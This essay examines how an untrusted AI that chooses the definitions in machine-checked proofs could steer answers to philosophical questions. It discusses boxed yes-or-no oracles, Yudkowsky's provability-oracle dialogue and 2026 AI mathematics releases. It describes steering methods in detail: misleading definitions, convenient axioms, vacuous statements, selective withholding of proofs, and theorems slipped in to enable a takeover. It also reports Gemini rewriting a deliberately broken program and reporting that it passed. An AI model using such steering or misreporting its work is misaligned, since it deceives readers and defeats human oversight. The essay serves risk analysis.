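# Verified but misleading formalizations: how an untrusted AI could steer answers to philosophical questions

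## What a verified proof guarantees and what it leaves to judgment

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the statement as written, which may differ from the one intended. For example, according to Fermat's Last Theorem, no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole-number exponent $n$ above 2. The usual wording doesn't mention that the natural numbers here start at 1. If an AI starts them at 0, as Lean does, it can take $a = 0$ and $b = c = 1$, and the proof assistant will certify a proof that the theorem is false. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses this hypothetical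 case to illustrate that formal verification shows that an argument establishes a formal statement, but does not rule out errors in translating the intended statement into the formal one.

Mathematicians agree that Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers, so anyone who reads the formal statement closely can see if it wrongly allows zero. But philosophers don't agree on what freedom, knowledge or a good life is. If an AI chooses the definitions and then gives a correct proof, readers may think it answers their question when it answers a similar but different one. An AI with aims of its own could use its choice of definitions to control which question gets answered.

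Formalization means restating an informal question or claim in a formal language, with explicit definitions and axioms. Axioms are statements that people assume without proof and can use in later proofs. A formalization is faithful if it means the same thing as the original, for the purpose at hand.

Such mismatches do happen. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) announced the result on a forum for Lean users. About forty minutes later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who cared about the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without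 which the problem follows from a known result. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the tool, believed that the Lean statement faithfully captured a strengthening of the problem on the website. On that account, the error was already in the wording of the problem before it was translated into Lean.

### What the software checks

In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A core program called the kernel checks a proof by mechanically checking that the object has the right type. This check is the same whether the proof came from a person, an automatic search or a language model.

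In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They define its kinetic energy as $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ and prove in a few commands that kinetic energy is never negative. Lean confirms the proof. The definition leaves out charge, spin and most of what a physicist might want to know about a particle, but Lean does not flag the omission. A theorem prover can settle whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but physicists have to judge whether that statement expresses the intended argument and whether its assumptions suit the system under study. They can at least check the model against measurements, which is not possible for a definition of moral responsibility.

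Lean's own manual puts the limit in the same place. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday use, a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem shows that the kernel has accepted its proof. A further command lists every axiom the proof rests on, so a reader can see whether it has a hole in it or uses anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The strictest check uses a tool named comparator, meant for authors who may be malicious. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and tests it against that statement. If the test succeeds, Lean's documentation for the tool guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list and passes the kernel. Every one of these checks presupposes that the formal statement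 is the right one, and the manual's list of risks that remain after comparator includes a misleading presentation of the theorem statement. (Flaws in the checking software, which the manual lists separately, are a different problem.)

Comparator suits cases where a trusted person writes the statement and an untrusted party supplies the proof. In philosophy, people will often want the AI to write the statement too, so Comparator would be checking the AI's proof against a statement the AI had chosen.

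### From a philosophical question to a theorem and back

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone is morally responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Turning this into a theorem and then using the theorem to answer the question takes seven stages.

1. Choose the informal question. People who ask about responsibility may care about blame, punishment or regret. Say the question is whether anyone deserves blame for a past act.
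2. Choose the framework. Possible worlds are a common choice: each world is a complete history with its own laws, and what "could" happen is what does happen in some relevant world.
3. Choose the definitions. A world is deterministic if every world that shares its laws, and its history up to any given moment, also shares everything afterwards. An agent could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in some world with the same laws and the same history up to the act.
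4. Choose the axioms. One is enough here: an agent deserves blame for an act only if she could have done otherwise.
5. State the theorem: in a deterministic world, nobody deserves blame for anything.
6. Prove it. Any world with the same laws and the same history up to the act has the same future, so the agent does the same thing there. She could not have done otherwise, and by the axiom she deserves no blame.
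7. Read the result back into ordinary language: "Determinism rules out blame."

The proof assistant covers only stage 6, the proof. It also rejects a badly formed definition or theorem, such as one that uses an undefined term, but it accepts a well-formed definition of the wrong thing.

Many philosophers who think that determinism leaves responsibility intact have read "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about this definition. If we change only the definition to this conditional one and keep the axiom word for word, the theorem fails. A model with two worlds shows this. In one world the agent chooses to lie and lies; in the other, whose past differs slightly, she chooses to tell the truth and does. Both worlds can be deterministic because their pasts differ. The liar could have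 done otherwise in the conditional sense, so the axiom no longer rules out blaming her. Lean would certify both the original theorem under the original definition and this counterexample under the conditional one.

The axioms are easier to check, up to a point. If the author enters the premise about blame through Lean's axiom command, it will appear in the list of axioms that any reader can print. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage this because incompatible axioms can undermine everything that depends on them. They prefer to write such premises into the theorem as explicit conditions. The author could also define "deserves blame" so that it already includes the ability to do otherwise. The list of axioms would then look ordinary, but the theorem would still depend on the disputed premise.

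Choosing the question takes judgment even in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Bloom had a fairly definite standard in what Erdős probably meant, but the question "Are we responsible?" has no single author whose intentions would settle what it means.

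No software checks how a proved theorem is summarized in English. The summary "Determinism rules out blame" omits the framework, the definition of ability and the axiom. In full, the result is that if blame requires the ability to do otherwise, and if that ability means doing otherwise in a world with exactly the same laws and past, then determinism rules out blame. Quoting only the short version presents a conditional result as an unconditional one.

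Language models can now attempt the translation themselves, a task called autoformalization. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, doubt that any amount of reliability would make this safe, because nobody can be sure that a model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. Their argument adapts a puzzle about rule-following that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. The puzzle was originally about people, so the argument may be too strong, since it would cast the same doubt on people, who seem to share concepts well enough to do mathematics. It is more convincing for words like "blame", which people already use in different ways.

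### Carnap's criteria for a good definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his four criteria. Similarity means that the new concept is close enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter. Exactness means that explicit rules govern its use. A concept is more fruitful the more general statements it supports, such as scientific laws or theorems. Simplicity is used to choose among concepts that already do well on the other three criteria. One of Carnap's examples is "fish". Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which once included whales, with a narrower one because many more general truths hold of the narrower one.

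A definition in a proof assistant is almost automatically exact. The theorems that follow from it give some indication of its fruitfulness, and its length is a rough guide to its simplicity. Whether a proof bears on the original question depends on how similar the definition is to the original concept, and the kernel provides no evidence about that. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a partial test for physics, which is to prove that the definition gives the right results in known special cases, symmetries and limits, and to treat those results like unit tests in software. The closest equivalent in philosophy is a verdict on a particular case, such as whether a particular liar deserves blame, but the opposing camps may well dispute the verdicts too.

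Carnap did not require an explication to match ordinary usage perfectly. It should depart from ordinary usage where doing so is useful, so a gap between a formal definition and the everyday word is not necessarily a fault, and the reader has to judge whether it matters for the purpose at hand. (P. F. Strawson objected to the method itself, because he thought replacing a concept changes the subject.) Tolerating such gaps is reasonable among colleagues who want the same thing, but it also makes it harder to object to a definition that someone chose for the conclusions that follow from it.

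### Why people want philosophy they can check

Some people want AI to help with philosophy because they expect large decisions to depend on it. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that a good future requires answers to hard moral questions that humans are likely to get wrong. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so capable AI systems might make progress in it quickly. The essay gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. It rates current models' philosophical answers as worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates. The main obstacle it names is that philosophical answers are "generally unverifiable".

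Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, worries about the same obstacle and is less hopeful. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compares philosophy to hands, which image generators once drew badly. Good training data is scarce for philosophy, as it was for hands. But anyone can recognize a hand with six fingers, and developers can take more photographs of hands. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, and it is hard to tell whether a new answer is better than the last one. AI could therefore fall behind in philosophy while it advances quickly in science and technology. Forethought, a research organization that interviewed Dai, asks whether the lag will leave AI wisdom "dangerously behind" its abilities in coding, math and science. In a reply under his own post, Dai writes that almost nobody trusts present systems to do philosophy, but many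 more people might if the systems seemed to improve without really improving, and it could be hard to change their minds.

An analogy with hands is weak evidence for a forecast. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophical competence may come by default with general intelligence, but admits that it may not. Formalization offers a little evidence for Dai's view. Krippendorf and colleagues find AI weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, and they explain this as Dai would predict. A failed proof produces an error message that the system can learn from, but there is no objective test of whether a definition matches the informal concept behind it. They describe the models as only slightly more brittle at definitions, and steadily improving. Still, the lag appears where automatic feedback is missing, even in a technical field where experts can correct the output.

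A machine-checked proof is appealing because readers who cannot tell whether an AI is wise can still tell whether the kernel accepts its proof. Krippendorf and colleagues state that, given a faithful formalization and a checked proof, confidence in the reasoning need not depend on the reliability of the AI that proposed it. But judging whether a formalization is faithful takes some of the competence that Dai expects to be scarce.

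### Untrusted systems and honest mistakes

An untrusted AI is a system whose aims may differ from its users' aims, so they accept its work only as far as they can check it. Calling a system untrusted does not imply that anyone has caught it misbehaving. Lean's manual adopts a similar policy when it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, along with code designed to trick the user.

Steering means moving people towards a chosen conclusion through how the question is put, without any false step in the proof. Most of the known mismatches between proof and question look like honest errors. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Human graders found 63 of its answers technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős intended. The proofs were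 written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof assistant. The mismatches usually arose because nobody had told the agent which conventions the website listing the problems used, so it picked another valid meaning of a technical term.

Even these unintentional misreadings often made the problem trivial, as one would expect from a search that stops as soon as it finds something provable. This resembles specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose, and it can happen without the system favouring any particular answer. Deliberate steering would favour a particular conclusion, whether or not it was the easiest to prove. Klowden and Tao describe a version of this in mathematics as theoretically possible, through the "hacking" of a shared library by subtle changes to key definitions. There seems to be no published experiment on deliberate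 steering in philosophy. The Erdős cases show that a sound argument can address the wrong question without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often a system with a motive would cause this or how well it would hide it.

It may be impossible to tell from a single proof which of the two has occurred. In the example about blame, an AI might define "could have done otherwise" as being able to act differently given the same laws and the same past, either because it reads the phrase that way or because it wants people to stop blaming one another, and the Lean file would be identical in both cases.

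## The case for using proofs from an AI nobody trusts

People may be able to use a Lean file without knowing what its author wanted, if the file would look the same either way. Advice is usually only as reliable as the adviser, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on its author's honesty.

Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Finding two smaller factors of 8,051 by hand may take a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. People don't have to read the whole proof either. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to more than a hundred pages. If a proof assistant checks a formal version of the proof, a reader needs to understand only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

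The argument is strongest when people write the formal statement before the AI sees it, so the AI can't influence the definitions or the axioms. If they also submit the statement's negation, the AI can't choose the answer either, because at most one of the two can be proved from consistent axioms. The AI can only return that proof or fail to. On this view, the missing hypothesis in Erdős problem 124 is a reason for people to word their problems carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they can use an untrusted prover.

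Proofs in ordinary prose don't offer the same protection. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers an internal OpenAI model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By contrast, Lean hosts a public leaderboard where new formal problems are reviewed before they join the benchmark, and the comparator tool then checks any solution outsiders submit. The leading system, from the company Axiom Math, has solved 264 problems, and counting them didn't require trusting the company.

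Lean proofs save people reading only if the definitions are short or familiar. The leaderboard asks for problems that people can state mostly with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, plus perhaps a page of extra setup. Many mathematicians already know the concepts in Mathlib. No comparable library exists for blame or knowledge, so a reader of formal philosophy would often have to study new definitions.

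### A boxed AI that can only answer yes or no

A forum post from 2022 applied the argument from checkability to an AI whose makers assume it is hostile. The hope was to get such a system's help against the dangers of other AI systems without giving it any influence. The AI sits in a box, meaning that it can affect the outside world only through a very narrow output. People give it a formal theorem, and it passes a proof to a checker. The checker outputs a single bit, 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. It discards the proof because a theorem can have many proofs, and the AI could pick one that carries a message to whoever reads it.

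This arrangement suits a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The factors 83 and 97, for example, are a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime. Other questions seem to have no short certificate. In the board game Hex, a proof that one player can force a win from some position may have to cover an enormous number of replies.

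For these harder questions the post turns to interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier that makes random choices in secret. In a standard illustration, the prover tries to convince a colour-blind man that two balls, which look identical to him, differ in colour. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. So the man can become almost certain of something he can't see, without trusting the prover. In principle, interactive proofs can settle every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation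 took. This result, written IP = PSPACE, covers perfect play in many games like Hex.

One reader objected that a single bit isn't very useful. If people ask whether a machine design exists, they learn from a 1 that it does, but not what it looks like. The post's author replied that a series of yes-or-no questions can extract the whole answer. To find the smallest prime factor of 8,051, people could ask whether it has a factor between 2 and 50 (no), then between 51 and 89 (yes), and keep halving the range until only 83 is left. A "no" also needs a proof, and interactive proofs can provide one even when there is no short certificate that something doesn't exist.

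The question must also have exactly one right answer. If people ask for any design that works, the AI can choose among thousands, and it might choose one with a hidden flaw. If they ask for the shortest working design, with ties broken alphabetically, only one design qualifies and the AI has no choice to make.

But it can still stay silent. Over ten questions there are 1,024 possible patterns of answering and not answering. An AI able to answer all ten could pick the pattern most likely to lead its users to the next question it wants them to ask, and eventually to a plan it prefers. The author considers this potentially fatal to the proposal and offers two partial remedies. People could stop using a system that they suspect of holding back, though this requires some idea of how hard each question is. They could also commit in advance to which question will follow each answer, though that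 would be a severe handicap if they don't already know how to get what they want. (The time the AI takes to answer is another signal, which people can remove by always waiting for a fixed period.)

An untrusted AI could also distort philosophy by withholding proofs. It might prove every theorem that is awkward for one theory of ethics while appearing unable to prove the ones that are awkward for its rival. Every proof would be correct and every statement would come from a person, but anyone who counted the results would get a lopsided picture. The AI would have much less influence this way than by choosing the definitions, because people could give the unproved theorems to another system.

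The author also names a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people most want to answer.

### What people would ask a proof oracle

A proof oracle is an imaginary system that can prove any mathematical statement that has a proof. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, another forum post, gives twenty uses for one. It was meant to refute the claim that mathematical provers would be no help in making AI safe. Several of the uses are philosophical, including finding out whether people have free will, whether God exists and whether the universe is deterministic.

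The oracle in this post has much more freedom than the boxed prover. It takes a problem about as precise as a Mathematical Olympiad question, turns it into a formal specification, proves the result and writes a summary for people to read. So the AI translates both the problem into formal language and the result back out of it, and a proof checker doesn't check either translation.

The entry on free will shows how much depends on that translation. It proposes proving either that the no-cloning theorem, which says that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, implies that nobody can know an agent's actions in advance, or that some agents are too complex for anyone to predict without simulating them. If the oracle proved either of these, people would learn that some agents are unpredictable. But nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay either, and few people would call the atom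 free. The entry on God has a similar problem. It suggests looking for statistical violations of natural law, which might reveal a God who answers prayers but not one who never intervenes.

Readers objected that nobody knows how to write many of the twenty items in formal logic. One pointed out that theorem provers normally take statements that somebody has already formalized. The list does include a proposed definition of a safe AI, which counts an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time and resources to study the world the AI creates, would agree that it is aligned. A commenter doubted this definition, arguing that people with finite memories can learn only so much and that heavily enhanced minds might no longer share human values. By contrast, the list also includes the Collatz conjecture, which nobody needs to interpret before trying to prove it. The conjecture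 is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

The author conceded that only two or three of the uses were practical with systems that people will build before the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs far beyond human control. But the author guessed that a boxed superintelligent prover would make most of them practical. That may be true of designing computer chips, which is also on the list. For free will, a stronger prover helps only if someone supplies the right statement to prove. If the AI supplies it, people must still judge the AI's choice of definitions.

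### Yudkowsky's dialogue

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, presents this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. In his dialogue on the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, Alice keeps restricting an AI until her friend Bob agrees that it might be safe.

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its makers can give it the stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. He adds that the restriction reduces what people can gain from the AI. If the AI's answer is the code for a second AI that acts freely in the world, the restriction hasn't made anything safer.

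Alice then seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, runs it inside several layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about people. Bob suspects that something much smarter than they are would find a way around this, perhaps by working out a good deal about humans from its own code. So Alice limits the output to a few bits, sent at fixed times, and asks the AI which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer the future. Nobody can check the AI's policy recommendation the way they can check a proof.

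Alice's last restriction removes the need to trust the answer. The AI may only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Bob accepts that the box could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he doesn't see how this would save the world. He works at MIRI, a research institute that studies how to make advanced AI safy, and says researchers there very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. Most of their work is coming up with the theorems, so he thinks the box would have advanced their field by only a week or a month.

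Alice's final idea is to let the AI suggest theorems. This would make it useful again, since it could propose a whole framework for building an AI and prove things about it. Bob now worries that it would include a subtle trick that later let it take over. Choosing the theorems lets the AI communicate a lot to people and gives it many ways to influence what they build.

Bob's figure of a week or a month is an informal guess about one small field, and nobody had a machine that could test it. His final worry also depends on people failing to notice what the AI has slipped in, and they will notice more easily with some theorems than with others. Still, the work he describes is closer to philosophy than to most mathematics. The proof about determinism and blame, for example, took only three sentences, and the dispute was over a definition.

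### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

AI-written proofs have become plentiful since Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced ten results on long-standing open problems, including some of Erdős's. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the solutions, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 at public rates. People then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, after which the model formalized each argument in Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript is 249 pages and the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

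A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that the company has published Lean formalizations of many of the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 42%, or about 156. OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, which may explain part of the difference.

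The October release supports the claim that machine checking makes untrusted proofs more usable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would not have accepted a formal proof that depended on the faulty step.

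Bob also seems right that fixed theorems are valuable in mathematics. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the problems on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, although AI systems drew up that ranking. But the releases don't test whether the boxed arrangement is safe, because OpenAI didn't use it. People read the manuscripts, and in August the model wrote the formal statements after finding the proofs. Mathematicians had long since settled what most of these problems meant, which provides an independent standard for judging the Lean versions. Even so, as of October 10 Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems.

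The model also had some freedom over what to prove. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, or about 100 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, the model suggested some of the theorems it proved, although nobody has claimed that it chose them for a hidden purpose.

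Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a related difficulty with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The prize problem has several versions. The proof covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, but most people mean the versions without such a force when they talk about "the Navier-Stokes problem". The independent review, which included checking that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, was still incomplete in September. So even with a famous problem whose wording was published, it took some care to establish which question the proof had answered.

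The risk of silence raised in the 2022 proposal applies here too. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and has not released data on which ones it failed to solve, so outsiders couldn't tell if a model had solved some of them and withheld the proofs. The obvious explanation for the unsolved problems is that they were too hard, and there is no evidence of anything else. But outsiders would need a list of the failures to apply the remedy of watching for suspicious ones.

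### Whether plentiful proofs help philosophy

A philosopher who could get a proof or a counterexample within hours would have good reason to write more formal statements. She could write fifty versions of the argument about determinism and blame, with different definitions of ability and principles about when people deserve blame, and submit each version along with its negation. The results would show which combinations rule out blame. She would have written every definition herself, so the AI could influence the results only by failing to answer. Some disagreements might turn out to rest on a premise that neither side had noticed.

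Results of this kind can matter a great deal. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable. One condition is that no single voter dictates the result, and another is that the group ranks one option above a second whenever every voter does. Arrow's theorem shows that people must give up at least one of the conditions, though not which one. An untrusted AI could safely prove theorems like this if people wrote the conditions, and if proofs took less work, people could try many more sets of conditions.

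However, the success of the October release depended on OpenAI finding thousands of problems that mathematicians had already stated, many of which lacked only a proof. Philosophy mostly lacks such problems, because philosophers more often still need an acceptable statement. If a philosopher spends a year on an argument and only a week of that on the formal proof, a perfect prover saves her a week. The fifty versions help more than this suggests, because seeing what follows from a definition can change her mind about it. But she still has to think of the fifty definitions and decide which, if any, captures what people mean by blame.

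Reading the results would take time as well. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the October manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof in Lean. Philosophers would face a similar backlog and would agree less about which results were relevant.

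Plentiful proofs therefore make human-written statements more useful in philosophy, mainly for learning what follows from a set of definitions and which principles conflict. They do much less to show which definitions are right. The 2026 releases are only indirect evidence for this, since they contain no philosophy and OpenAI did not treat its model as an adversary, but they suggest that the difficulty of producing proofs will not limit formal philosophy for long. Once proofs are easy to get, people will be tempted to save time by asking the AI to write the definitions too. If they do, they will lose the protection of writing the statement themselves.

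## How an AI that chooses the definitions can steer the answer

Whoever chooses the formal statement can often choose the conclusion too. This is the main objection to letting an untrusted AI write its own definitions, and it is why Bob, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, worried as soon as Alice let the AI suggest theorems. The AI can't prove every conclusion from a given set of definitions and consistent axioms. But most philosophical words have several defensible definitions, and an AI that proves theorems quickly can work out which conclusions follow from each before it shows any to a reader.

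Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who work on proving AI-written software correct, compare proofs to statistics in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a post in LessWrong's *Secure Program Synthesis*. People can mislead with valid proofs, just as they can with accurate statistics. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists five ways in which statements that passed a proof assistant's checks have differed from the mathematics people had in mind. They include mismatched definitions, missing or extra assumptions, and a different goal in place of the original. As far as anyone knows, these were accidents, but an AI that wanted a particular conclusion could make the same changes on purpose.

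### Changing a definition or adding an axiom

An AI asked whether people ever act unselfishly could define a selfish act as one that the agent does to satisfy a desire of her own, and assume that people always act on some desire of theirs. It follows that every act is selfish, even when a woman jumps into a river to save a stranger, because she wanted to save him. In ordinary use, people are selfish when they put their own benefit ahead of other people's, and the proof has no bearing on how often they do that. But most readers will take a summary such as "All acts are selfish" in the everyday sense.

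Dougherty and von Hippel think people very often misdefine a concept in ways that make the proof trivial. Their example is a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves what programs do. If the proof assumes that every program eventually stops, it may be close to useless. They also once asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a sorting program they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the program so that it worked, tested its own version and reported that the program had passed. An AI could do the same to a philosophical argument by repairing a weak premise while formalizing the argument and then certifying the repaired version.

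Adding an axiom can steer the answer just as effectively. Suppose the question is whether animals have rights, and the AI assumes that only beings who can accept duties have them. Dogs can't accept duties, so dogs have no rights. The proof is two lines long, and the whole dispute is about whether the axiom is true. Readers can test the axiom by checking what else it implies. Newborn babies can't accept duties either, so it implies that they have no rights, and many people would reject it for that reason. However, an AI that expected this objection could instead assume that only members of species whose adults can normally accept duties have rights, which still excludes dogs but no longer excludes babies.

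Sometimes the convenient axiom is widely accepted. Dougherty and von Hippel mention the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that something exists without giving a way to find it. It is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody would be alarmed to see it listed among a proof's axioms. But someone who wanted the proof to yield a program that computes the answer might get nothing they could run. Dougherty and von Hippel expect AI systems to drift towards such axioms because they make proofs easier.

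Honest philosophers also consider the conclusion when they choose premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, start from the slogan that "every formalization is an interpretation". They use theorem provers to interpret arguments, assuming that whoever made the argument meant something valid. They discard formal translations in which the conclusion doesn't follow, and look for unstated premises that would make it follow without contradicting the other premises or merely assuming the conclusion. Even a simple argument has a vast number of possible translations, and the software may need to run hundreds of tests on them.

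This kind of charity is sensible when trying to understand an argument. But an AI that favours one conclusion could follow accepted practice at every step and still be charitable to only one side. It could search hard for premises that repair the arguments for that conclusion, and translate the opposing arguments literally, leaving their gaps in.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a test that offers some protection, taken from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A good translation shouldn't turn an intuitively wrong argument into a valid one. The definition of selfishness fails this test because it validates "She saved him because she wanted to, so she acted selfishly." But the test depends on people agreeing that the argument is wrong, and somebody who already believes that everyone is selfish won't agree.

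### Shrinking the question

An AI can also keep the usual meaning of the key word but change which cases the theorem covers. If people ask whether everyone benefits from a certain set of social rules, the AI might state its theorem for all "agents" and define an agent as someone who can offer others something in exchange. The theorem could then be true of healthy adults but leave out infants and many severely disabled people, for whom the answer was most in doubt.

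In the extreme case, the theorem applies to nothing. For example, an AI could define a free contract as one whose parties know all of its consequences. Nobody knows all the consequences of anything, so no contract is free by this definition. The statement "every free contract is fair" then has no exceptions, so logicians count it as true. "Every free contract is unfair" is true for the same reason, and the AI could choose which of the two to prove. Statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions are called vacuous.

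Submitting the negation as well, which helps when people write their own statements, wouldn't expose the problem here. The negation of "every free contract is fair" is "some free contract is not fair", which is false because there are no free contracts. It works better to ask the AI for an example of a free contract, or for a proof that every free contract is unfair.

Proof assistants can accept vacuous statements. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one from kinetic theory, which studies the motion of large numbers of particles. The statement was about a class of functions that contained only the zero function, so it held trivially. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught it. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents translating a textbook sometimes wrote statements so loosely that unintended objects could satisfy them, which made later results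 trivial to prove. When agents inherited a faulty statement, they also tended to work around it instead of correcting it. In a philosophical theory built this way, a single bad definition could appear hundreds of pages before the main theorem.

### Choosing what the language can express

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. For example, they think a man who drowns a swimmer does something worse than a man who watches a swimmer drown when he could easily have saved her. If an AI represents each act only by its outcome, as a list of who lives and who dies, the two acts have the same representation. Any rule that assigns a moral status to representations must then give both acts the same status, so it follows in one line that killing is no worse than letting die when the outcome is the same.

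The formalization contains no false axiom for an opponent to reject. She can't add her own view as a rival axiom either, because the difference between the two acts can't be expressed in the formal language. She would have to object that the AI's definition of an act should have included how the outcome came about, but many readers will skip that definition because it looks routine.

Physicists have encountered an innocent version of this problem. *Formalization of QFT* (2026) describes a project to put parts of quantum field theory into Lean with AI help. While the AI wrote code, people's most important job was to check that the key definitions were correct and that the AI had not silently moved the problem into a more familiar mathematical setting. Having a language model translate the Lean code back into English did not reliably catch such errors on its own. In philosophy, a model might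 similarly default to well-documented frameworks, such as those that score outcomes with numbers, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Two populations and three definitions of "better"

Simple arithmetic can show how the choice of definition affects the answer to a question such as which of two populations is better. Population A has 10 people, each with a welfare of 10. Population Z has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 1, which means that their lives are only just worth living.

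An AI could define "better" in at least three ways that philosophers have taken seriously. It could compare populations by their total welfare, $\sum w_i$, by their average welfare, or by the sum $\sum (w_i - c)$, which measures how far each person's welfare is above or below a critical level $c$ that the AI chooses. On the last definition, an extra person improves the population only if her welfare is above $c$. The table uses $c = 2$.

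| Definition of "better" | Score of A | Score of Z | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total | 10 × 10 = 100 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | Z is better |
| Higher average | 10 | 1 | A is better |
| Higher critical-level sum | 10 × (10 − 2) = 80 | 1,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000 | A is better |

Lean would certify all three theorems. They don't contradict each other, because "better" names a different relation in each, but the English summaries do.

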